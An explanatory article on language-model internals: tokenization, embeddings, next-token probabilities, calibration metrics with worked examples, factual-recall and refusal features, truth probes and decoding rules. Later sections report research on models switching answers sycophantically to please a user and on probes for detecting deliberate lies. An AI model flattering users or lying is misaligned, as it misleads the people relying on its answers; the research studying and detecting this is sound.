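# Token embeddings, next-token probability and confident wrong answers in language models

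## What a language model does when it answers, and how confidence is measured

A large language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these models to write answers, picking one piece after another according to those probabilities. The same procedure produces true and false answers, and a false answer can be as fluent as a true one. The probabilities behind an answer, a percentage the model attaches to it, or hesitant wording might warn a reader of an error. Researchers call all three "confidence", although they are different quantities and often don't match.

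### From a question to a date

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters (the trained numbers inside the network). They asked it for the day and month of first author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three separate attempts, the model answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so all three dates are wrong.

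In the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain step by step how a model processes a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*. A model processes a question about a birthday in the same way.

1. The chat software joins the user's question to the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and to any earlier conversation.
2. A tokenizer cuts this text into tokens, each of them a word, a piece of a word or a character, and gives each token its index number in a fixed vocabulary.
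3. The model replaces each index number with an embedding, a learned vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that stands for the token.
4. The layers of the network transform these vectors and mix in information from the earlier text, which leaves a hidden state at each position.
5. From the last hidden state the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, the next-token distribution.
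6. A decoding rule picks one token, say "03", either by taking the most probable one or by drawing at random according to the probabilities.
7. The software adds that token to the text and runs the network again to get the hyphen, and then again to get the month.
8. The loop stops when the model produces a special end marker, and the user sees "03-07".

None of these steps looks up the date or checks it against a record. If training has tied a name firmly to one date, the next-token distribution will concentrate on that date. Otherwise, the probability spreads over many dates, and the decoding rule still returns one of them. The simplest explanation for getting three dates in three attempts is that each was drawn at random from a spread-out distribution. Many assistants can also call a search engine, which adds the search results to the text in step 1 and leaves the rest of the loop unchanged.

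### Base models and assistants

Developers first train a model only to predict the next token of a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text, and this is often different from answering. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure from OpenAI's GPT. Given a prompt to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a reasonable prediction, since the prompt could well appear in a list of similar requests. A base model given the question about Kalai's birthday might continue with a question about somebody else's.

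Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three stages. In instruction tuning, the model trains on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with answers, and learns to predict the answers. Preference alignment then compares pairs of responses to the same prompt and shifts probability towards the one that a human or another model preferred. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems, where correct answers earn a reward.

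All three stages change the parameters and therefore the probabilities, but the loop that generates the answer stays the same. A base model's probabilities estimate which text comes next in a corpus. An assistant's probabilities also reflect raters' preferences and graders' rules, which do not always favour truth. For example, Jurafsky and Martin print a preference pair about whether ketchup is a smoothie, in which the preferred response falsely claims that Americans call all bottled processed foods "smoothies".

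### False answers and confidently false answers

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement presented as fact. "Plausible" excludes garbled text and spelling mistakes, which language models now rarely produce. Kalai and colleagues separate hallucinations that contradict the prompt from those that contradict the outside world. In their example of the first kind, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although there is only one. The wrong birthdays are examples of the second kind.

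"Presented as fact" is the harder part of the definition. Among possible replies to the birthday question, "3 July" is false and gives no warning. "Possibly 3 July, but I am not sure" gives the same false date but also a reason to check it. "Sometime in autumn" is true but vaguer than the question asked for, and "I don't know" is an abstention. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, would keep the word "hallucination" for the unhedged error. They call an error with a suitable hedge "a hypothesis offered for consideration".

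Under this narrower definition, a model that hedged every sentence would never hallucinate, but it would also help no one. Yona and colleagues accept this and ask that each hedge reflect the model's uncertainty about that particular answer, so that the model hedges when it might well contradict itself on another try and doesn't when it would probably give the same answer again.

By that standard, the birthday example shows a mismatch, because DeepSeek-V3 gave a different date each time without hedging any of them. Asking again would have revealed the inconsistency, but a single answer gave no sign of it. A model can also give the same wrong date every time. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes". Even a faithful report of the model's own uncertainty would not expose them, so finding them requires an outside source.

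### Signals of confidence

Token-level confidence is computed from the next-token distributions. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). In an invented example, a model gives "03" a probability of 0.20, the hyphen 0.99 and "07" 0.25, so the product is about 0.05. Longer answers get smaller products simply because they have more factors, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which gives this same answer a much higher confidence of about 0.37.

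These probabilities belong to strings of text, so "3 July", "July 3rd" and "His birthday is on 3 July" divide the probability of a single answer among them. To get round this, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample several replies to the same question, use another language model to reduce each reply to a short standard answer, and count the answers. The semantic confidence is the share of the most common answer. For Kalai's birthday, each of the three dates appeared once, a share of one third, although three samples are too few for a good estimate. The reasoning, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) puts it, is that a confident model should give stable answers when it generates repeatedly. Stable answers can still be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

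Stated confidence, which papers usually call verbalized confidence, is the number or phrase a model writes when asked how sure it is. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, for example, Kim and Kang (2026) prompt the model for its best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 that the guess is correct. The model writes this probability as it writes everything else, one token at a time. Brom and Weigang (2026) point out in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that neither next-token training nor preference training requires the number to match how often the answers are right. Some developers do train for this match, which requires an additional training goal.

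Stated and token-level confidence can also be combined. One method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model state its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, each standing for a ten-point band, and then averages the midpoints of the bands, weighted by the probability the model gives each digit. A model that gives the digit 9 a probability of 0.6 and the digit 5 a probability of 0.4 would most likely write 9, which stands for 95%, but the weighted average is 79%.

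The remaining signal is behaviour, since a model may hedge, express doubt or abstain. Users respond to this without having asked for a number. They also respond when it is absent, because a date given without a hedge looks like one somebody has looked up. Users and most software built on these models see only the text, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, so in practice people rely on stated confidence and behaviour. Good token probabilities do not ensure good stated confidence, or vice versa, so a claim that a model "is well calibrated" means little unless the reader knows which signal the researchers measured.

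### Scoring confidence against accuracy

Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, meaning that 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, because a single answer, such as a person's birthday, is either right or wrong and can't show whether 70% was the correct confidence.

For example, a model answers twenty questions, ten at 90% confidence and ten at 60%. It gets seven of the first ten right and five of the second ten, so its accuracy is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Three standard measures describe how good its confidence was.

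Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In the example:

ECE = (10/20) × |0.70 − 0.90| + (10/20) × |0.50 − 0.60| = 0.10 + 0.05 = **0.15**

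On average, confidence differs from accuracy by 15 percentage points, and here it is too high in both groups. The ECE alone does not show whether confidence is too high or too low, because the formula takes the absolute value of each gap.

The Brier score works answer by answer and needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

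Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

The seven right answers given at 90% confidence contribute 0.01 each, and the three wrong ones contribute 0.81 each. The five right answers given at 60% contribute 0.16 each, and the five wrong ones contribute 0.36 each.

Brier score = (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.16 + 5 × 0.36) ÷ 20 = 5.10 ÷ 20 = **0.255**

A lower Brier score is better. The three wrong answers given at 90% confidence account for 2.43 of the 5.10 total, nearly half, because the score penalizes confident errors heavily.

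AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a bet. Someone draws one right answer and one wrong answer at random and bets that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet wins, with a tie counted as half a win by the usual convention. A value of 1 means the right answer always has the higher confidence, and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

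The 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones in the example make 96 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 7 × 5 = 35 pairs, the right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one has 60%, so the bet wins. The two confidences tie in 7 × 3 + 5 × 5 = 46 pairs, and the bet loses in the other 5 × 3 = 15.

AUROC = (35 + 46 ÷ 2) ÷ 96 = 58 ÷ 96 ≈ **0.60**

This model's confidence is of some use. Someone who accepted only the answers at 90% would be right 70% of the time instead of 60%. The same person would be badly misled by the number itself, since "90%" came with three errors in ten. Changing the labels while leaving the answers alone separates the two qualities:

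| Confidence on the two sets of ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% (the example) | 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.60 |
| 70% and 50% | 0 | 0.230 | 0.60 |
| 60% on all twenty | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

The second row corrects the probabilities without changing the ranking. The third row is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. Yona and colleagues also use this case to show that calibration does not imply the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The uninformative third row even gets a better Brier score than the original model, because the score penalizes wrong probabilities as well as poor separation. So an ECE near zero is weak evidence on its own, and so is a good AUROC if someone means to act on the percentages.

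An AUROC of 0.60 is low, but even confidence scores with a much higher AUROC fail to separate many wrong answers from correct ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that was wrong on 25% of questions and had an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5% by abstaining on low-confidence answers, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%.

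A small sample can also make a model look miscalibrated. Even if a model is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, it will get seven or fewer right in a sample of ten about 7% of the time, so the gap in the example could be partly due to chance. Brom and Weigang warn that ECE comes out too high when groups contain few answers, and that its value depends on where one draws the group boundaries.

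Whether stated or token-level confidence looks better can depend on the metric and on the prompt used to compute token probabilities. Kim and Kang compared the two on identical answers from five open models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, across four sets of questions. When they computed the token probabilities after the bare question, token-level confidence had the better average ECE (0.309 against 0.433), but stated confidence had the better average AUROC (0.702 against 0.568). When they computed the probabilities of the same answers after the prompt that had originally produced them, the AUROC of token-level confidence rose to 0.757, higher than that of stated confidence.

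## How tokens become vectors, and how a model recalls a fact or seems to

The probabilities a model computes and the percentages it writes both result from arithmetic on vectors. Following that arithmetic from the tokenizer onwards helps explain where a wrong birthday comes from.

### Tokens and the embedding matrix

Developers usually build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large sample of text, joins that pair into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. Frequent words end up as one token each, while rarer strings remain split into several. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, "DEEPSEEK" becomes the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K.

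A language model stores its embeddings in a table called the embedding matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Qwen3-1.7B, the small open model that is the main subject of Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), has about 152,000 rows of 2,048 numbers each. That makes 311 million numbers, nearly a fifth of the model's parameters. To look up an embedding, the software copies the row with the token's index number. The rest of the sentence doesn't affect this step, so "May" gets the same vector in "born in May" and in "Theresa May".

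Before training, the rows contain random numbers. At each training step, the model predicts the next token of a real text, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters, including the rows, to give the token that came next a higher probability. "March" and "July" appear in similar contexts, for instance after "on the 3rd of" and before a year, so they receive similar adjustments and end up with similar vectors. The vector for "Paris" ends up further away because the word appears in different contexts.

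The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The dot product *a* · *b* multiplies the matching numbers of the two vectors and adds up the results, and |*a*| is the length of vector *a*. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Here are three invented embeddings of three numbers each:

- March = (3, 1, 0)
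- July = (3, 0, 1)
- Paris = (0, 1, 3)

Each has length √10, so the denominator is always 10:

- March and July: (9 + 0 + 0) ÷ 10 = **0.90**
- July and Paris: (0 + 0 + 3) ÷ 10 = **0.30**
- March and Paris: (0 + 1 + 0) ÷ 10 = **0.10**

One could read the first number in this example as a measure of how much the token is like a month. In real embeddings, though, a property such as being a month usually corresponds to a direction that involves many of the numbers.

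### Why a wrong date is still a date

The model uses token vectors a second time when it computes the logits. The logit of a token is the dot product of the last hidden state with an output vector for that token, and in Qwen3-1.7B the output vectors are simply the rows of the embedding matrix. Suppose that the text so far is "His birthday is in" and that the layers have produced the hidden state (2, 0.5, 0.5). With the invented vectors, the logits are:

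- March: 6 + 0.5 + 0 = **6.5**
- July: 6 + 0 + 0.5 = **6.5**
- Paris: 0 + 0.5 + 1.5 = **2.0**

After conversion to probabilities, each month is about 90 times as likely as Paris. The two months are equally likely because this hidden state encodes that a month comes next but not which one, yet the decoding rule will still pick a month.

This is why wrong answers tend to be of the right type. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a title that would suit a computer scientist and a year between 2002 and 2007. All the titles were wrong, and the correct year is 2001. The surrounding words were enough to determine the form of the answer and roughly the right decade, which made the errors harder to notice. Closeness between vectors reflects how people use words, and people use "March" and "July" in similar ways, so closeness doesn't show which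 month is correct for a given person.

### What tokenization hides

An embedding does not list the letters of its token. The row for EEP, for example, has no entry recording that the token contains two Es and a P, though a model can learn spelling indirectly from training texts that spell words out. To count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", the model therefore has to work out the spelling of four tokens and add up the Ds in each. DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers of 2 and 3 were typical of the time. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues also tried Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did about as badly and sometimes gave answers as high as 6 or 7.

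DeepSeek-R1 got it right. R1 is a reasoning model, whose post-training led it to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It spelled the word letter by letter, noted whether each letter was a D, and arrived at 1. The hyphens it put between the letters made them separate tokens, so it could count the letters in its own text instead of inferring the spelling from four vectors. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, and conclude that V3 was the poorer model for this task. Reasoning models still count letters this way, and an assistant that can run code can use a short program, but a model that has to answer in a single token can do neither.

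Glitch tokens make a model produce bizarre output, although the prompt looks normal to a reader. Researchers asked text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, about "TheNitrome", and it answered that curry is a type of dish. When they put a space after "The", the model correctly described Nitrome, a game studio. It also wrote "Distribute" when they asked it to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp".

The usual explanation is that developers built the vocabulary from one sample of text and trained the network on another. A username or a piece of program code may be common enough in the first sample to get its own token but hardly appear in the second. That token's row receives few useful adjustments during training, so the later layers get a vector they never learned to handle. With the added space, "The Nitrome" consists of different tokens, which the model has seen often. The sentence about curry was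 grammatical, so an almost meaningless input vector did not disturb the model's fluency.

### From embeddings to hidden states

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that pass the embeddings through a stack of similar layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part (often called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), which processes information within each position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*).

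For attention, the model computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector at every position. To update the position of "Jordan", for example, it takes the dot product of the query there with the key at that position and at each earlier one. It converts these scores into weights that sum to one, then adds up the values using those weights, which brings information from the highly weighted positions to "Jordan". In "Michael Jordan", a large weight on "Michael" lets the model distinguish the basketball player from the country and the river. Each layer runs many of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, and each head has its own learned way of computing queries, keys and values.

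The feed-forward part then compares the vector at each position with many learned patterns and adds a particular vector for each pattern that matches. An association such as "Michael Jordan" with "basketball" could plausibly be stored here, since the model can add information at this step that isn't in the prompt.

Both parts add their results to the vector already at the position instead of replacing it. The hidden state thus starts as the embedding and accumulates contributions from each layer. By the middle of the stack, "May" in "born in May" and "May" in "Theresa May" have very different hidden states, although they began with the same embedding.

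### Recalling a fact

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, traced factual recall in two versions of Google's open model Gemma 2 (about 2 and 9 billion parameters) and found much the same route as earlier researchers had found in other models. In the early layers, attention heads merge the parts of a name into the hidden state at the name's last token. In later layers, other heads move the relevant attribute from there to the final position of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token.

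The evidence comes from activation patching. The researchers ran a model on a prompt about a song it could answer questions about, then on the same prompt with an unknown song. They copied one hidden state, or the output of one attention head, from the first run into the second. If this shifted the prediction towards the first run's answer, the information that mattered was at that position and layer. The decisive position was the end of the song's name in early layers and the end of the prompt in later ones.

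Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced a two-step recall in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. They gave the model a sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". To see how, they looked at features, which are directions in the model's internal vectors that researchers can match with recognizable concepts. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" favoured the word "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used the intermediate step at least in part, though the researchers also found a shortcut that led directly from Dallas to Austin.

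In the toy example, recall adds a vector to the hidden state (2, 0.5, 0.5). If a head retrieves the July birthday and contributes (0, −1, 1), the hidden state becomes (2, −0.5, 1.5). The logits are then 7.5 for July, 5.5 for March and 4.0 for Paris, which makes July about seven times as likely as March. Without this contribution, July and March have equal logits, and the model still picks one. The reader sees a month either way and can't tell from the word "July" whether the model retrieved anything.

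### Names that the model recognizes

A model that could detect when it lacks a fact could report that instead of guessing. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a signal of missing facts using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the models about their attributes. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

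Across all four types, some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. The clearest were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the best feature for unknown entities responded to altered names such as "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", while the matching feature for known entities responded to the correct names. As a check, the researchers tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff, and the unknown-entity features were active more often on these.

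The researchers then tested whether the features affect what the model does. On 100 questions about unknown entities, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused some and invented answers to the rest. Increasing the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to nearly 100%, and removing its direction from the model's parameters reduced them sharply. The feature also affected recall: when it was strong, the later attention heads put less weight on the name. The dictionary came from the base model, but its features also steered the chat model, so post-training probably linked refusals to an existing signal. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers had to add vectors about twice as long as the hidden state. These results show that the direction can cause refusals, but how much it contributes in ordinary use is less certain.

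Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and worked out more of its parts. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user puts a question to the assistant. Features for known entities and known answers suppress this group, and the model then goes on to answer. For an unfamiliar name the suppression doesn't happen and the refusal goes ahead. Changing the strength of the features changed the replies:

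| Request | Usual reply | Intervention | Reply afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sport of Michael Batkin (unknown) | An apology that it has no record of him | Strengthen the known-answer features | A seemingly random sport, once even chess |
| The sport of Michael Jordan | "Basketball" | Weaken the known-answer features | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| A paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers | An admission that it can't name one | Strengthen the known-answer features | An invented answer |
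| A paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher | A famous paper that he did not write | Weaken the known-answer features | Eventually a refusal |

Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and most of the effects required making features far stronger than they normally are. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they publish are the successes.

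### A familiar name without a stored fact

The Karpathy example is the most relevant to confident errors. Asked to name one of his papers, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a landmark paper by other people. The known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and so they suppressed the "can't answer" features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that recognizing the name was enough by itself for the model to answer. The tokens of that title were probable because Karpathy's name is linked with deep learning, the request calls for a title, and a famous deep-learning title fits both.

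On this account, recognizing a name and retrieving a particular fact about it are separate computations, and whether the model refuses to answer depends too heavily on recognition. An unfamiliar name is relatively safe, because nothing switches off the default refusal. The risk of a confident wrong answer is greatest for people and subjects that appear often enough in the training text to be familiar but whose papers, dates or prizes the model has not stored. The evidence for this in Claude is a single worked example, but results from a much smaller model also support it.

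Kazei gave Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions, including 153 about obscure facts from before its training cutoff, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. The model got about two thirds of the obscure questions wrong and refused none of them. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after the cutoff, nearly all of which mention a year. So a recent date in the question seems to have prompted the refusals, and not knowing the answer didn't lead the model to refuse when the question looked ordinary.

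Kazei also pushed the hidden state in a direction that favours refusal. This changed the opening words of most wrong answers to those of a refusal, such as "As an AI", but only about a third of the replies went on to refuse. The others went back to giving an answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the hidden state produced refusals at the same rate. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into invented answers and left the correct answers correct. In this model, the direction mainly affects how a reply begins and has little to do with whether the fact is present.

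### Looking for truth in hidden states

Since training places words by their use, one might conclude that a model's vectors hold no information about truth at all. For the embeddings this is nearly right. The row for "July" is the same in a true sentence and in a false one. Hidden states depend on the whole sentence so far, and researchers can test what they contain with a probe. They collect hidden states for statements that they know to be true or false and train a simple classifier on them:

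P(true) = σ(*w* · *h*)

Here *h* is the hidden state (usually after subtracting the average), *w* is a learned vector called a truth direction, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the probe classifies new statements correctly, the hidden states contain something that correlates with truth.

Probes do very well on simple facts. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" with Llama 3.1 8B, and their probe was almost perfect from the fourth of 32 layers onwards. The vectors therefore contain some information about truth.

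It is harder to tell what the probe detects. Poulis and colleagues applied the same probe to negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 its AUROC was close to 0, so it ranked nearly every false sentence above nearly every true one. The early layers probably encode whether the city and country belong together, and a negated sentence is true only when they don't. From the middle layers on, the probe worked on both affirmative and negated sentences.

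The probes did poorly on statements that took several steps to check. A probe trained on statements about lists of two cities ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille") had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. In arithmetic, probes did well with one operation and much worse with two or three. The harder statements were also longer, so length may explain part of the drop. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the truth directions, and for simple facts the new directions were almost at right angles to the old ones.

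Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on a wider range of material. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. To study sycophantic answers, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, asked again with a made-up biography of an expert user who preferred a particular option, and collected the cases in which the model switched to that option. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55 on these cases, barely better than chance.

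A probe trained on all the material did well on all of it, including the sycophantic answers. Ying and colleagues infer that a general truth direction exists alongside many narrower ones, and that training on one kind of statement often misses it. This is a fair reading, but it gives little help in detecting errors in a situation that nobody has labelled yet. Detection was also worse after post-training. When the researchers left out the ethical statements, probes trained on the other four kinds detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. Pushing the hidden states along the general direction slightly lowered the model's performance, so a probe can read this information even if the model doesn't use it.

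Detectors for deliberate lies have had similar trouble. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), most earlier probes reached an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on one set of tests. On a test designed to separate lying from compliance, all but one of them fell below chance. Some had evidently learned features that merely accompanied lying in their training examples.

### Detecting the model's own errors

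Catching hallucinations means flagging a model's own wrong answers, which is different from judging statements someone else wrote. Some results look encouraging. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to give one of about 50 candidate values. When it gave a wrong one, a probe on the final layer recovered the correct value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. The hidden state often contained the right answer, but the model failed to use it.

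In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) looked for where such information gets lost. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 candidate conclusions from logical premises. Half followed from the premises, and the other half contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time, so it scored exactly 50%. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even for types of argument the probe wasn't trained on.

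Most of this information had reached the output. The difference between the logits for YES and NO ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89. Suppose the YES logit leads by 5 for a valid conclusion and by 3 for an invalid one. The order is right, but both leads are positive, so the model answers YES to both. Requiring a lead of at least 4 would give the correct answer each time. Villuri and colleagues fitted a correction of this kind and raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. In the version with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the logits nearly disappeared (0.989 against 0.980).

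In this experiment, the prompt contained all the premises. The internal signal seems to be weaker when a question depends on recall. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. In ordinary text, the feature was active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information. It distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, which is well above chance but hardly better than the 0.71 in the simulation by Yona and colleagues, where abstaining meant losing so many correct answers.

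A probe can also score well without detecting anything about the model's knowledge, because some questions are harder than others. A classifier given only the wording may learn that questions about recent events or minor films usually get wrong answers, and a probe could learn the same pattern. Kazei therefore trained both kinds of classifier and counted only the probe's lead over the wording-only one. For Qwen3-1.7B on the 784 questions, this lead was 3 percentage points or less, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, it was 21 to 25 points on two public sets of trivia questions. When Kazei moved the Llama probe from one set of questions to another without retraining, the probe kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome.

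Size doesn't explain the difference between the two models, because a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did hardly better than the smaller one. Kazei points out that Meta's post-training for Llama 3 trained the model to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and that the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing comparable. Such training might strengthen the signal, but the three models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

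Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, used an even stronger baseline. They built an error detector from everything available without access to hidden states: the question, the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated samples. Then they measured how much adding hidden states improved it. In one task, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters had to supply identification codes from catalogues of computer security weaknesses and attack techniques. Hidden states raised the AUROC by only about 0.004, but there was little room for improvement, since a detector given only the code already reached 0.98 for one model. Multiple-choice questions on security left more room, and hidden states improved on the fullest version of the baseline by 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B. Hidden states therefore contain some extra information about errors,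 but a good detector without access to them already captures most of what they offer.

These studies mostly used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the balance may be different in the much larger models behind current assistants. But at any size, a probe should be unable to find an answer that the model has not computed or stored. Villuri and colleagues also tested whether models could tell if an ant following a list of moves on a grid ends up at a given point. When the list was too long for the model to keep track of, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.58, because there was hardly any computed answer to find. Similarly, if the model never stored a person's birthday, a probe might detect that the name is unfamiliar, but no probe can recover the date, because it is not in the hidden states.

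## How next-token probabilities become a written answer

When asked for someone's birthday, a model computes a hidden state at the last position of the prompt and turns that vector into a token in the same way whether or not it has stored the date. The written token doesn't show how close the other candidates were in probability.

### Softmax and temperature

Comparing the last hidden state with every token's output vector gives one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. With a temperature *T*, as in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the formula is:

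P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ ÷ *T*) ÷ sum over all tokens *j* of exp(*z*ⱼ ÷ *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. In the earlier example the months led Paris by 4.5, and at temperature 1 a lead of 4.5 always makes a token about 90 times as likely as the one it leads, because e^4.5 ≈ 90. Adding 10 to every logit, or subtracting 10, leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they can't show that all the candidates are poor.

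Suppose the text so far is "His birthday is in" and only four months are serious candidates, with logits of 2.0, 1.8, 1.7 and 1.5. At temperature 1, the exponentials add up to 23.4, and the probabilities are:

- March: 7.39 ÷ 23.4 = **32%**
- May: 6.05 ÷ 23.4 = **26%**
- June: 5.47 ÷ 23.4 = **23%**
- October: 4.48 ÷ 23.4 = **19%**

At temperature 1, March is the most likely month, but the model would write another month about two times out of three. At temperature 0.1, dividing by the temperature multiplies every logit by ten, so March's lead over May grows from 0.2 to 2. March now gets about 84%, May 11%, June 4% and October less than 1%. The chance of getting March three times in a row is about 59%, compared with 3% at temperature 1.

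The logits are the same at temperatures of 0.1 and 1, so the model has no more information about the birthday at the lower setting. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) states that temperature "does not change what the model knows". Getting the same answer repeatedly at low temperature therefore doesn't prove that the model knows it. Users of a chat app usually can't see its temperature setting.

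Repeated sampling can mislead at ordinary temperatures too. If October is the right month, March will still be the most common answer across a large number of samples at temperature 1, and more samples only make that result more certain. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, looked for this pattern by sampling 20 answers to each of many multiple-choice questions. When the majority answer was wrong, the wrong samples clustered on one option far more than random choice would predict, and often all of them agreed. The clustering was stronger in larger models and in reasoning models. Some of it comes from looking only at questions with a wrong majority, since a wrong answer needs many samples to win the vote. The result is still a reason to be cautious about semantic confidence, which measures this kind of agreement.

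### Rules for picking a token

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares decoding to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, one for each token, with lengths equal to the probabilities. Temperature resizes the pieces. Greedy decoding throws no dart and takes the longest piece. Truncation removes the short pieces before the throw and stretches the others to fill the line. There are three common ways to decide which pieces to remove:

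- Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens.
- Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to more than *p*.
- Min-p keeps every token that has at least a set fraction of the top token's probability.

Applied to the four months, the rules give these chances:

| Rule | March | May | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 32% | 26% | 23% | 19% |
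| Temperature 2, no truncation | 28% | 26% | 24% | 22% |
| Temperature 0.1, no truncation | 84% | 11% | 4% | 1% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, *k* = 2 | 55% | 45% | 0 | 0 |
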